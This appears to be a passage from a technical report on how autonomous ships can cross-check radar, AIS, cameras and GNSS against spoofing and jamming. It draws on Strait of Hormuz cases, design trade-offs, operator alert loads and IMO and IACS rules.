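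The false positions formed lines and circles on ship-tracking maps. In March, ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking platform MarineTraffic replayed the AIS data and found that these tracks did not match the ships' reported headings. In *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, Jacobs reports that an analyst at the maritime data company Windward saw a live map showing hundreds of ships bunched into near-perfect circles, some of them on land. Neither Iran nor any foreign military had acknowledged responsibility when Jacobs wrote.

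### How one false signal displaces many ships

Because AIS positions normally come from GNSS, interference changes the positions ships report, even when their crews are not falsifying them. One transmitter can affect every receiver in range. A spoofed signal imitates what a receiver at a chosen point would pick up from the satellites, and any ship that accepts it calculates its own position as roughly that point, wherever it really is. If the chosen point moves along a line or around a circle, all the ships appear to move with it. This would explain the shapes on the maps, although tracking data alone is not enough to identify the equipment that produced them.

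When a false signal gives ships the same position, the errors do not cancel as they do in a uniform shift. Suppose an autonomous vessel and 18 ships around it all get the same false position. The vessel subtracts its own position from theirs and gets a distance of about zero for each, so its display puts all 18 AIS contacts on top of the vessel. The radar echoes still appear at the ships' real positions, with no AIS contacts to match. If the vessel knows its true position by other means, such as matching radar echoes to the coast, the display puts the AIS contacts at the false point instead, but the echoes still have no match.

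A cross-check that lowers confidence in every unmatched contact would therefore mark 18 real ships as doubtful. With the values assumed earlier for DFCR, a real ship's radar echo that started at 0.60 would lose 0.3 on each of two checks and end at zero. The same ship's AIS contact, starting at 0.75, would fail all three checks and also end at zero. A camera could restore some confidence in the echo, but only if the ship was close enough to recognise.

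Interference also makes a missing echo much weaker evidence that a contact was invented. In the earlier example, one AIS contact in a thousand was false, and five missing echoes in a row raised the probability that a contact was false to about 76%. If interference also displaces 30% of the AIS positions in the area, most of the displaced ships have no echo at their reported positions either. Only about one in 300 of the AIS contacts still unmatched after five scans is then an invented ship. The missing echoes still show that the AIS positions are wrong, but they hardly help to distinguish an invented ship from a real one that is somewhere else.

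Comparing the number of unmatched radar echoes with the number of unmatched AIS contacts can help a little in telling displaced ships from ghosts, which are AIS contacts with no ship behind them. Eighteen of each suggest displaced ships, whereas a nineteenth AIS contact suggests a ghost. The count is unreliable near Hormuz because ships there have reason to switch AIS off. JMIC reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard particularly pressures ships with AIS on, and JMIC expects crews to keep transmitting "unless constrained by security threats". Each ship that switches AIS off leaves a radar echo with no matching AIS contact, which makes an extra AIS contact harder to notice.

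Another test is to compare a ship's course with its heading, as MarineTraffic did. An AIS message contains both the course over the ground, which comes from GNSS, and the heading, which on large ships usually comes from a gyrocompass. A ship whose bow points south-west is not travelling north-east at 12 knots, and a receiving vessel can detect that contradiction from a single message, without radar. The test has to allow for wind and current, which can push a slow ship well off its heading, and it misses a false track that happens to match the ship's heading.

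### Official advice and the effects on radar

Authorities have in effect told crews to cross-check by hand. Schuler reports that in March the EU's Maritime Security Centre – Indian Ocean (MSCIO) warned that navigation systems in the region were "highly likely to be unreliable" and urged ships to rely more on radar and visual navigation. The year before, during interference in the Red Sea, MSCIO (2025) advised ships to consider traditional, non-electronic methods. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS, and The National reports that shipping companies are telling captains to retrain in basic navigation.

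The advice makes sense because neither radar echoes nor the view from the bridge depends on satellites. According to the March warning, however, the disruption also affected radar and communications. The warning did not specify what happened to the radar, but there are at least two possible explanations. Interference on the radar's own frequency could hide echoes or create false ones, or the echoes may have been sound and only the display wrong. Many radar displays overlay AIS contacts and can take the ship's speed from GNSS, so bad satellite data can clutter the screen or distort the calculated courses of other ships while the measured distances and bearings stay correct. A vessel loses an independent source if the echoes are corrupted, but keeps it if only the display is wrong, provided that its software reads the echoes directly.

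The advice would also be harder to follow on a vessel with no crew on board, because it has only cameras for visual navigation. If interference also disrupts its link to shore, the vessel has to rely on its own image recognition when an independent check is most needed.

### A tanker that did not exist

On the weekend of 21 and 22 November 2026, an Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan*, Persian for "line breaker", appeared on MarineTraffic and other tracking platforms. By Monday its signals put it beyond the US forces blockading Iranian ports, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). No ship had got past them since the blockade resumed in July. The AIS data suggested a loaded crude tanker bound for Zhoushan in China, and one social media post gave its draught as 22.5 metres.

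Two tracking companies exposed the false report of an Iranian tanker in the Strait of Hormuz. The first denial came from the monitoring service TankerTrackers on 22 November, and was carried in Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026). MarineTraffic wrote the same day that its latest satellite imagery "shows no matching vessel at that location", in a post reproduced in Proto Thema's *Μυστήριο με το ιρανικό τάνκερ που δήθεν έσπασε τον αμερικανικό αποκλεισμό*. MarineTraffic concluded from the missing ship and the inconsistencies in its identity that the signal was AIS spoofing.

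The identity was easy to fault because *Khat Shekan* had no IMO number, which a ship keeps throughout its working life, and no record of earlier voyages. Several other tracking services did not list it. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), a repost of another outlet's account, adds that its call sign belonged to the *Stolt Bobcat*, a chemical tanker then in Tarragona, Spain. Iran's state broadcaster denied that any convoy had set out to break the blockade and blamed misread tracking data, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran refutes attempt to break US Naval blockade*.

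This was the kind of ghost that DFCR handled best, an AIS contact that no other sensor supported. A ship a few miles from the reported position could have checked it by radar in seconds, because a supertanker gives a very strong echo. But it is unclear whether ships in the strait received the false messages. FleetLeaks notes that the signal's origin is unconfirmed. Tracking platforms gather AIS data from many receivers, so a false report can enter their records without a transmission near the supposed ship. The case therefore supports checking AIS against independent imagery, but it did not test any vessel's own defences.

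### Real ships with false details

A forger who uses a real ship's identity avoids most of these mistakes. *Zombie ship using fake ID to shuttle Iranian oil* (Tahir, 2026) describes a ship that sailed through the strait in March under the name and IMO number of the *Jamal*, which had gone for scrap the year before. Arsenio Longo, founder of the company Huax, inferred from changes in the ship's reported draught that it had unloaded off Oman, probably into other tankers. Unlike *Khat Shekan*, this ship was physically present at the position it reported, so radar and camera would have confirmed the AIS message unless the ship differed noticeably in size from the real *Jamal*.

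Other crews gave false details to protect themselves. In June 2025, crews on about 55 ships near Hormuz used AIS to claim that their ships carried Russian oil or had Chinese owners, hoping that Iran would not attack them, according to a Reuters report relayed in Republika's *Бродови кои пловат низ Ормутскиот Теснец се маскираат во руски или кинески*. Such lies matter little for collision avoidance, because an autonomous vessel can keep clear of a tanker without knowing who owns it, as long as the tanker reports its true position, course and speed.

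Some operators falsify their ships' positions too. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) examined the AIS track of the tanker *Skipper*. The track first showed the effects of outside interference. Within hours it began to show unrealistic movements, which SkyTruth attributes to deliberate falsification by the operators. When Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, passed over at 02:39 UTC on 6 July, it detected nothing at the position *Skipper* was broadcasting, although a tanker 333 metres long should have shown up clearly.

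Global Fishing Watch applies the same comparison more widely to look for ships over 80 metres long that Sentinel-1 repeatedly fails to detect at their AIS positions. Requiring repeated failures keeps a ship from being wrongly suspected because of one bad match, but it gives less protection to a ship that spends weeks in a jammed area.

| Case | What AIS got wrong | Radar echo at the reported position? |
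|---|---|---|
| Ships off Ras Al Khaimah, March 2026 | Position, through interference | Usually none |
| *Khat Shekan* | The ship's existence | None |
| *Skipper* | Position, probably on purpose | None |
| Ship posing as the *Jamal* | Identity | Yes |
| About 55 ships, June 2025 | Cargo or ownership | Yes, if their positions were true |

The three cases without an echo call for different responses. A vessel can ignore a tanker that does not exist, but it still has to avoid ships whose reported positions have been shifted by interference, since they may be close by. A remote operator cannot tell which situation applies from a low confidence score for the AIS contact.

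### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

The 304-metre container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which collects reports from merchant ships, had received several matching accounts of GPS interference lasting hours, according to India Seatrade News. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS position made large jumps before the grounding and at one point lay some 80 kilometres inland.

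Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* listed the cause of the grounding as under investigation. The claim that interference was responsible comes from private companies. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Windward, a tracking company, considered spoofing the likely cause. Pole Star Global, another tracking company, concluded that false signals had misled the crew. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) presents this company analysis as confirmation, but it is not an official finding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed that interference was the cause.

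The AIS data are good evidence that the reported position was false, but weaker evidence that this put the ship aground. A jump of 80 kilometres on to dry land is obvious to anyone on the bridge, and software can reject it without a second sensor because no ship moves that fast. Interference could still have caused the grounding if a smaller error went unnoticed, or if the crew knew that GPS had failed and then made a mistake when working out their position by other means. A better consistency check would help in the first case, and a better substitute for GPS in the second. Radar would have been of limited direct use in either case because it cannot detect a submerged reef. It can only help the crew work out their position from the coast or charted marks.

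### The collision of the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*

The oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in the Gulf of Oman and caught fire shortly after midnight on 17 June 2025, during an earlier conflict between Israel and Iran. According to The Daily Star's *Oil tankers near Iran appear to be in rural Russia*, tracking data had shown the *Front Eagle* on land in Iran two days before the collision, and Windward had counted nearly 1,000 ships affected by interference in the Gulf since that conflict began.

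Al Shouk (2025) reports that the UAE's energy ministry attributed the collision to "a navigational misjudgment by one of the vessels". According to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025), the finding was preliminary and the ministry did not link the collision to the interference. Frontline, which owns the *Front Eagle*, also described the collision as a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* stresses that there was GPS interference in the area at the time, but this does not establish that the interference contributed to the collision.

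gCaptain's *Two Oil Tankers Collide and Catch Fire Near Strait of Hormuz* quotes the most detailed account of the movements, from TankerTrackers. The *Front Eagle* was heading south at 13.1 knots when it turned to starboard and struck the port quarter of the *Adalynn*, which was heading south-east at 4.8 knots. If the tracks are right, the ships were approaching each other at no more than about 10 knots before the turn, or one nautical mile in six minutes. However, the tracks probably come from AIS, so they may be inaccurate in an area with this much interference.

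International rules require tankers of this size to carry radar and every ship to keep a proper lookout, so both crews should have had ways to detect each other without satellites, but the ships still collided. The ministry's finding does not establish whether one crew failed to notice the other ship or saw it and turned the wrong way. Better sensor fusion might have helped in the first case, but not in the second.

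Lookouts also fail when there is no interference. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* describes a collision in Texas between the ship *Yangze 7* and the towboat *Miss Peggy*. The towboat's captain did not detect the ship coming up from behind, and the ship's bridge team did not detect the towboat until it was less than a ship's length ahead.

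### What the record leaves out

Interference affected 970 ships a day in June 2026, or about 29,000 cases over the month, with many ships counted on more than one day. This count does not show how many crews noticed a false position on the radar and sailed on safely, and crews have little reason to publicise an error that did no harm. Accident numbers do not show this either, because many ships avoided the danger. Schuler reports that large numbers were waiting at anchor or in port in March, and that MSCIO was advising ships not to enter the strait.

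Crews also defend themselves in ways that fusion software usually cannot. An officer who has read a warning can distrust GPS for the whole passage, before any two instruments disagree, and can radio another ship to ask its position. But software can compare every contact on every scan without fatigue or distraction. The experience of crewed ships is therefore a poor guide to how often an autonomous vessel would make mistakes under the same interference.

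The record is also largely limited to attacks that show up in AIS. Jamming and spoofing are visible on public maps because the affected ships broadcast wrong positions. If an adversarial patch hid a boat from a vessel's camera model, both vessels' AIS positions would stay correct, and a remote operator reviewing the footage might blame spray or glare for the missed detection. The lack of such attacks in the record is therefore no evidence that none has happened, and trials such as those on Bauza's software are a better guide to the threat.

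## Design choices and what each one costs

A designer has to prepare a vessel both for interference that shifts reported positions across a whole area and for a camera model that misses an object in plain view. Most available measures reduce one risk but raise another, and several take up the time of the vessel's supervisors ashore.

### Which sensors to add

*Cyber security risk assessment of navigation sensors in maritime autonomous surface ships* (Haatainen, 2026) covers GNSS, AIS, radar, lidar, electronic charts and inertial sensors. Haatainen concludes that attacking a single key technology is fairly easy and cheap, but that disabling a ship's navigation requires simultaneous attacks on several. This conclusion is based on published research and an interview with one academic, not on attacks against a ship. The six technologies are also not independent of one another, because AIS, electronic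 charts and inertial sensors all normally depend on GNSS.

Adding identical sensors gives little protection against causes that affect all of them. Suppose each sensor has a 5% chance of corruption during a voyage, and 40% of that risk comes from causes that affect every sensor of its type. The chance that two identical sensors are both corrupted is 0.4 × 5% + (0.6 × 5%)², or about 2.1%. With a third identical sensor, the chance that all three are corrupted is still about 2.0%. For two sensors of different types, with only 10% of the risk coming from shared causes, the chance that both are corrupted is about 0.7%.

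A satellite receiver can combine GPS with Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems. However, Galileo's E1 signal is at 1575.42 MHz, according to Haatainen, the same frequency as the main civilian GPS signal, so one jammer can block both. Using a second frequency band forces the attacker to cover more of the spectrum, but all the signals are still weak and usually arrive through one antenna.

The table compares other additions. The cost ratings come from the review of restricted visibility by Liu and colleagues.

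| Addition | What it can check | Weakness it may share with existing sensors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second visible-light camera | Bearing and class | Darkness, fog, the same adversarial patch | Low to medium |
| Thermal camera | Bearing and class, also at night | Heavy rain | Medium to high |
| Radar on the other marine band | Distance and bearing | Waves, a shared heading sensor | Medium to high |
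| 3D lidar | Distance and shape at short range | Fog, rain, snow | High |
| Car-type radar | Distance and speed at short range | Heavy rain | Medium to high |

Adding a radio direction finder would provide the bearing from which a transmission arrives. The survey *Enhancing Maritime Cybersecurity through Operational Technology Sensor Data Fusion* suggests using one to locate ships that neither radar nor AIS reveals. It could also check AIS positions. If an AIS message places a tanker to the north but the signal arrives from the east, the reported position is wrong.

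A direction finder would be particularly useful in an area like the Strait of Hormuz. When interference gives 18 ships the same false position, the direction finder could still match each ship's messages to the radar echo on the same bearing. With an accuracy of 5 degrees, it would place a transmitter 4 nautical miles away to within about 650 metres on either side, so it could not tell apart ships that are close together. It would also fail to detect a ship that uses another ship's identity but reports its own true position.

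The survey lists 47 publications that combine radar and AIS to improve tracking, but only four that do so to detect cyber threats.

The equipment a sensor relies on matters as much as the sensor itself. International rules for integrated bridge systems require that the failure of one subsystem trigger an alarm and not disable the others. Wright points out that a degraded sensor has not failed in this sense. It can pass its built-in tests and still spread its errors to every system that uses its data. In Wright's trials, interference with the heading sensor distorted the radar picture, so a second radar connected to the same heading sensor would have added little protection. A second heading sensor of another type might have added more, at lower cost.

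Separate power supplies and network connections prevent a single fault from disabling both the radar and the camera. A separate clock is cheap too. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 10 parts per million gains or loses about 0.9 seconds a day. For a contact closing at 40 knots, that produces a position error of about 18 metres, which is small enough for most consistency checks, so the vessel can run for a day without taking its time from GNSS.

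### Where to combine the data

Early fusion keeps weak evidence that late fusion discards. Suppose software reports an object only if the data are at least 100 times more probable with an object present than with empty water. A boat produces a weak echo with a ratio of 20 and a dim shape in the camera image with a ratio of 15. Separate detectors would discard both. If the two sensors' errors are independent, early fusion can multiply the ratios to get 300 and report the boat.

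Corrupted evidence combines in the same way. Suppose a strong radar echo gives a ratio of 5,000, but an adversarial patch makes the camera image appear 1,000 times more probable if the water is empty than if a boat is there. The combined ratio is 5, and the boat disappears from the display. A designer could prevent the camera from lowering the ratio by more than a factor of five. The combined ratio would then be 1,000, and the boat would stay on the display, but the camera would be less effective at clearing away false radar echoes.

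Late fusion can recover some of the weak evidence if each detector also passes on its doubtful detections with their scores. This requires more processing, because ten times as many candidates from each of two sensors make a hundred times as many possible pairs.

A vessel can also run a joint detector alongside the separate ones and let it add contacts but never remove them. The vessel could then find faint boats without letting an attack on the camera erase a radar contact. It would need enough computing power to run both kinds of detector, and an attacker could still use the joint detector to create false contacts. Neither arrangement would help with an object like the specially shaped traffic cone, which both the camera and lidar models missed.

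If the software keeps the sensors' reports separate until it has matched them, as Liu and colleagues do in NavEYE, it also preserves a record for later. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) calls for ships to store operating data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Lists of detections take little space, but a video stream of 10 megabits a second fills about 3.2 terabytes in 30 days. Without the video, an investigator might not be able to tell a patch from spray on the lens.

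### A kayak that looks like a ghost

A kayak normally has no AIS, reflects little radar energy and covers only a few camera pixels until it is close. A false radar echo on open water looks much the same to a cross-checking system, because it has no AIS message or camera detection to support it.

The software can treat the two more fairly if it weighs each missing report by how likely the sensor was to produce one. Suppose a radar echo a mile away has an even chance of being a kayak, 95% of kayaks have no AIS, and the camera detects only 10% of them at that distance. If neither AIS nor the camera reports anything, the odds fall from 1 to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, so the probability of a kayak drops only slightly, from 50% to 46%. The fixed penalties assumed earlier for DFCR would reduce the score of the same echo to zero.

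The same calculation lowers the odds much more for a supposed tanker. If the radar and camera each detect 99% of tankers at that distance, and one of them detects nothing, the odds that the tanker is real fall by a factor of a hundred.

The more lenient treatment also helps an attacker who can produce a weak radar echo, because the software would accept it as a possible small boat. However, Walter and colleagues consider convincing false echoes very difficult to create, so a designer can accept radar contacts without AIS more readily than AIS contacts that should have an echo but do not. If interference has displaced a real ship's AIS position, the autonomous vessel can still avoid that ship, as long as the software keeps the ship's radar echo as a separate contact.

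### Avoiding a contact without trusting it

A vessel can steer round an object detected by radar without trusting the type, course or destination in the AIS message attached to it. This is harder if the software uses a single confidence score to decide both whether to avoid the object and whether to trust its AIS data, because doubt about the object's identity may then lead the software to ignore the object.

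The decision to avoid a contact depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that the object is real and in the way, L the loss from a collision, and c the cost of a turn, turning is worthwhile when

p × L > c, or p > c / L.

Suppose a needless turn costs $200 in fuel and time, and a collision that kills a kayaker counts as a $10 million loss. The vessel should then turn for any contact with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being real. In a narrow channel, the turn might carry a 1% chance of a grounding that also costs $10 million, which adds $100,000 to the expected cost of turning and raises the threshold to about 1%. If a contact has a 0.5% chance of being real, the vessel should turn in open water and slow down in the channel.

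These thresholds are far below the 0.3 at which the Plymouth detectors discarded a contact, but the numbers are not directly comparable because a detector's confidence is not a measured probability. The designer first has to find out how often contacts with a given score are real, using recordings that include small craft and ordinary false alarms.

A low threshold lets an attacker steer the vessel with false targets. iTrust, SUTD (2023), a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, warns in its guidelines for autonomous ships that fictitious targets fed to a collision-avoidance algorithm can force a ship onto a track the attacker has chosen. Limiting how far the vessel may leave its route reduces this danger. IMO calls for an autonomous system to stay within predefined limits around the planned route and to alert the master if it has to depart from the plan.

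Suppose the limit on deviation is half a nautical mile and each ghost pushes the vessel 0.2 miles to the same side. The third ghost would take it past the limit, so the vessel slows and calls the operator instead. The attacker has delayed the vessel but has not driven it onto a shoal. If the third contact is real, however, the vessel cannot avoid it by turning wider, so it needs to start slowing early.

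Uncertainty about the other vessel's type is harder to handle, because the type can change which vessel has to give way. If the autonomous vessel turns while the other is still far away, it can often pass clear before it matters which one should give way. Turning early makes the route longer, and there may be no room for it in dense traffic.

### What to do when sensors disagree

IMO considers a ship degraded when one system goes outside the conditions it was designed for but the ship can still operate safely. If the ship can no longer stay within its own operating limits, it should enter a predefined fallback state, such as stopping. Each system should be able to detect when it is outside its own limits, but a GNSS receiver may be unable to detect that it is being spoofed, so the ship has to compare the receiver's output with radar or another independent source.

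| Response | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the doubtful source less weight | The software can tell which source is wrong | It may favour the corrupted one |
| Slow down | The conflict concerns something ahead | Delay, weaker steering, longer exposure |
| Hold position | The vessel's own position is reliable | It may obstruct traffic |
| Call the operator | There is time, and the link works | Workload and a possible wait |

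Reweighting suits a conflict among three independent sources. With only two, slowing down is safer because it does not depend on choosing the right source. Slowing from 10 knots to 5 increases the time a vessel takes to reach an object one nautical mile ahead from six minutes to twelve.

Holding position can be unsafe because a vessel that uses GNSS to stay in one place will follow a false position. With the 20-metre-a-minute drift from the Danish experiment, it would move 300 metres in a quarter of an hour while its display showed it stationary. If it stops its engines instead, a one-knot wind drift or current carries it about 150 metres in five minutes. So before it stops, it needs a way to measure its movement without GNSS, or water shallow enough to anchor in.

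An attacker may want the vessel to stop, as the Bauza did whenever it detected an object during a loss of communications. IMO prescribes a fallback state for a ship that loses communication after a security incident. The ship has to be able to maintain that state until secure contact resumes, so the state should be safe for hours. Where the risk assessment calls for more than one fallback state, they should be independent. "Hold position" and "return to port" are not independent if both rely on the same satellite receiver.

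The right response also depends on the cause. Rain usually passes, whereas an attacker may continue for as long as the vessel stays in range. Wright proposes training software to recognise the causes of sensor degradation from patterns in the image, in the signal's frequencies and over time. The training requires large amounts of normal data and examples of attacks, so the software may mistake a new kind of attack for a fault or bad weather. If the cause is unclear, the vessel should choose a response that is safe whether or not it is under attack.

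### How many alerts an operator can handle

Calling the operator works only if the operator can respond in time. Neither the Plymouth nor the Danish experiment tested this. If an operator supervised four vessels that each sent six alerts an hour, and each alert took two minutes on average to investigate, the alerts would occupy 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the operator's time.

If the alerts arrive at random and the operator handles them in order, the average wait before the operator looks at one is

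S × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where S is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the operator's time that alerts occupy. The formula assumes that handling times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. With these figures the average wait is eight minutes. A vessel travelling at 10 knots would reach a kayak one mile ahead two minutes before the operator even looked at the alert. If the number of alerts falls by half, the average wait drops to about 80 seconds.

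Handling urgent alerts first would help, as long as the software ranks them correctly. An attacker can still flood the queue with plausible false contacts near several vessels. Each vessel should therefore start slowing down when it sends an urgent alert, without waiting for the operator to reply.

Under IMO's rules for alerts, one situation should produce no more than one alert if practicable, and the system should keep the number of high-priority alerts low. A screen that covers several ships should group alerts by ship and let the operator pass some of them to a colleague. Abnormal situations that affect more than one autonomous ship should count as alarms.

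Grouping related alerts helps during area-wide interference. If 18 ships around a vessel report the same false position, a separate warning for each would obscure the suspected satellite interference. A single alert about the interference, with the affected contacts listed underneath, would be more informative and quicker to read. However, the operator might miss an invented ship or a real attack on one contact within the larger event.

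The operator also needs enough information to judge the conflict. Wright doubts that watchkeepers who know sensor theory but have little practical experience can reliably recognise degraded sensors. Showing the raw radar echo, camera view and AIS position side by side would be more useful than showing a lowered score, but would need more bandwidth. IMO calls for operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" when they take over, but does not specify how many minutes they need or how many ships one operator may oversee.

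### The computer, the network and the software supply

A small second computer could run a basic check on a compromised fusion computer by reading the radar directly and looking for persistent echoes close ahead. If the fusion computer reported no object there, the second computer would slow the vessel and warn the operator. It would need its own network connection and different software, and waves would sometimes trigger it. But because its task is simple, engineers could test it more thoroughly than the full fusion system.

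Network separation limits how far an intruder can spread. iTrust at SUTD recommends isolating important systems from less secure ones and monitoring traffic for signs of a break-in. For sensor fusion, this means a compromised office computer or satellite terminal should have no route to the radar or camera data. Separation also makes maintenance less convenient, since technicians may have to transfer updates by hand, and the devices they bring aboard can carry malware.

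The connection to shore needs a similar barrier. IMO calls for a separate mechanism that can safely cut off the remote operations centre's communications and control if someone compromises the centre. The ship should then enter a fallback state or pass to another control station. Cutting off the centre protects the ship from false commands, but also removes the person who might have noticed a false sensor picture.

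Attacks through software updates are harder to prevent. iTrust advises owners to check seals and hash values before installing a product. A hash value is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered even slightly. Checking it reveals changes made after the manufacturer published the hash, but not malicious code that an insider added earlier, which Wright considers the most likely route. An owner can reduce the damage by updating one sensor at a time and comparing it with the others for a few days, but this delays security fixes and would not expose code that stays dormant for longer.

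iTrust at SUTD warns that attackers could also flood a collision-avoidance system with meaningless data and prevent it from processing genuine readings. Limiting the number of contacts keeps the computer running, but the system has to discard the least urgent ones first, because discarding at random could remove the contact for a real boat nearby.

Hardened camera models are useful, but retraining them brought only a modest gain in the Plymouth trial, which suggests that they are not a substitute for independent sensors.

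### What authentication can prove

Authentication checks the origin of a signal, which a consistency check can't do. Galileo has offered it as a regular service on its open signal since July 2025, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellite sends its navigation data with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, then releases the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver uses the key to recalculate the code and checks that it matches the one sent. An attacker would need the key before its release to forge the data.

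OSNMA protects the data in the signal, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. Haatainen describes attacks that record GPS signals and replay them after a delay, which usually gives the receiver a wrong position, speed and time. A replayed Galileo signal would still have a valid authentication code. A receiver with an independent clock can reject long delays, but a quartz clock that drifts by almost a second a day would not detect a delay of a few thousandths of a second. Authentication also does not prevent jamming. A vessel with OSNMA therefore still needs to compare its satellite position with radar or another source.

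Authenticating AIS messages with digital signatures would strain radio channels that are already crowded in busy ports. An ordinary position report contains 168 bits, and a common type of signature would add 512, making the report about four times as long. Proposals therefore include signing only some messages or sending the signatures over another channel.

The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) has more capacity than AIS, and IMO has allowed it as an alternative. IMO adopted performance standards for the equipment in May 2026 and approved guidelines for its use on board. But ships with the older equipment will remain in traffic, and a vessel that ignored unsigned messages would lose much of its information about them.

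Requiring a valid signature would have exposed the *Khat Shekan* if no authority had issued keys to a ship of that name. It would not help when interference shifts a ship's reported position, because the ship would sign the false position. The ship that posed as the scrapped *Jamal* could also have passed the check if its operators had obtained the old ship's keys before the authorities cancelled them. Authentication therefore needs a reliable register of ships and keys as well as new radios. A valid signature can raise trust in a contact's identity, but a missing signature should never be a reason to ignore a radar echo.

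### What the rules require

Existing rules cover parts of these choices, but they deal mostly with equipment failure and access to computers.

| Text | Status | Relevant content | Test against deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO radar standards, 2004 | Equipment standard | Detection, matching of AIS and radar | Not specified |
| IMO integrated navigation standards, 2007 | Equipment standard | Comparison of independent sources | Not specified |
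| MASS Code, 2026 | Non-mandatory | Risk assessment, fallback, security, testing | Not specified in its chapters on these subjects |
| IACS E26 and E27 | Classification rules for new ships | Cyber resilience of the ship and its systems | Tests of computer security, not of false sensor signals |
| iTrust guidelines, 2023 | Voluntary | List of threats, protective measures and a checklist | Cannot require any |

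IMO's 2004 radar standards describe how a display should match AIS and radar data. If the positions and movements agree well enough, the display shows one contact, by default with the AIS symbol. If the data later become too different, the display should split them into two contacts without raising an alarm, which spares a bridge crew many needless alarms. On an autonomous vessel, however, the split may be the first sign of spoofing, so the software should at least record it and check other contacts for the same change.

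The 2007 integrated navigation standards come closer to a consistency check. They call for the system to verify data automatically by comparing at least two independent sources, where available, and to warn when the comparison fails or is impossible. Two satellite receivers that agree under ordinary conditions may also both accept the same false signal, so a designer who wants protection from spoofing has to choose sources that work on different physical principles.

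The MASS Code includes much of what the evidence favours. Its risk assessment covers cyber incidents and events that affect several systems, and the ship's builder or owner has to verify that the chosen protections work. It defines validation as testing in normal, abnormal and adverse conditions, and calls for remote operators to take part in realistic scenarios before certification. But its chapters on risk assessment, system design, software, security and navigation do not specify a test with spoofed positions, invented contacts or altered images. The ship's flag state has to approve the test plan and could add such tests.

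Many of the vessels in the published trials would fall outside the Code. It applies only to cargo ships, which rules out a passenger ferry like the GreenHopper, and it excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service. IMO only invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage, so a survey boat the size of the Bauza might operate under national rules alone.

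The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical standards for most of the world's merchant fleet, has two sets of cyber resilience requirements, E26 for the ship as a whole and E27 for individual systems and equipment. Both apply to ships contracted for construction since July 2024. They cover measures such as dividing networks into security zones, controlling access, and detecting and recovering from incidents. These measures make it harder to change a radar reading on its way to the fusion computer, but they do not establish whether the computer would accept a false but properly formatted AIS message received by radio.

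iTrust, SUTD took E26 and E27 into account in some of its recommendations. Its guidelines concentrate on ships that people control from ashore with nobody on board, and recommend penetration tests for satellite terminals and engine-control software. They describe false targets as a threat, but they are advice from a university centre, and the document's terms leave their use at the reader's own risk.

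IMO has time to add deception tests before the mandatory version of the Code. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* says a working group is to prepare a framework for an experience-building phase from December 2026. IMO plans to use the results of that phase to develop the mandatory Code in 2028. Flag states could use the phase to collect comparable figures from replayed voyages. These could include the largest position error before an alarm at several rates of drift, and the share of real small boats that the system loses when an attack disables one sensor. A trial with operators would then show how many alerts they answered before the vessel had to act.
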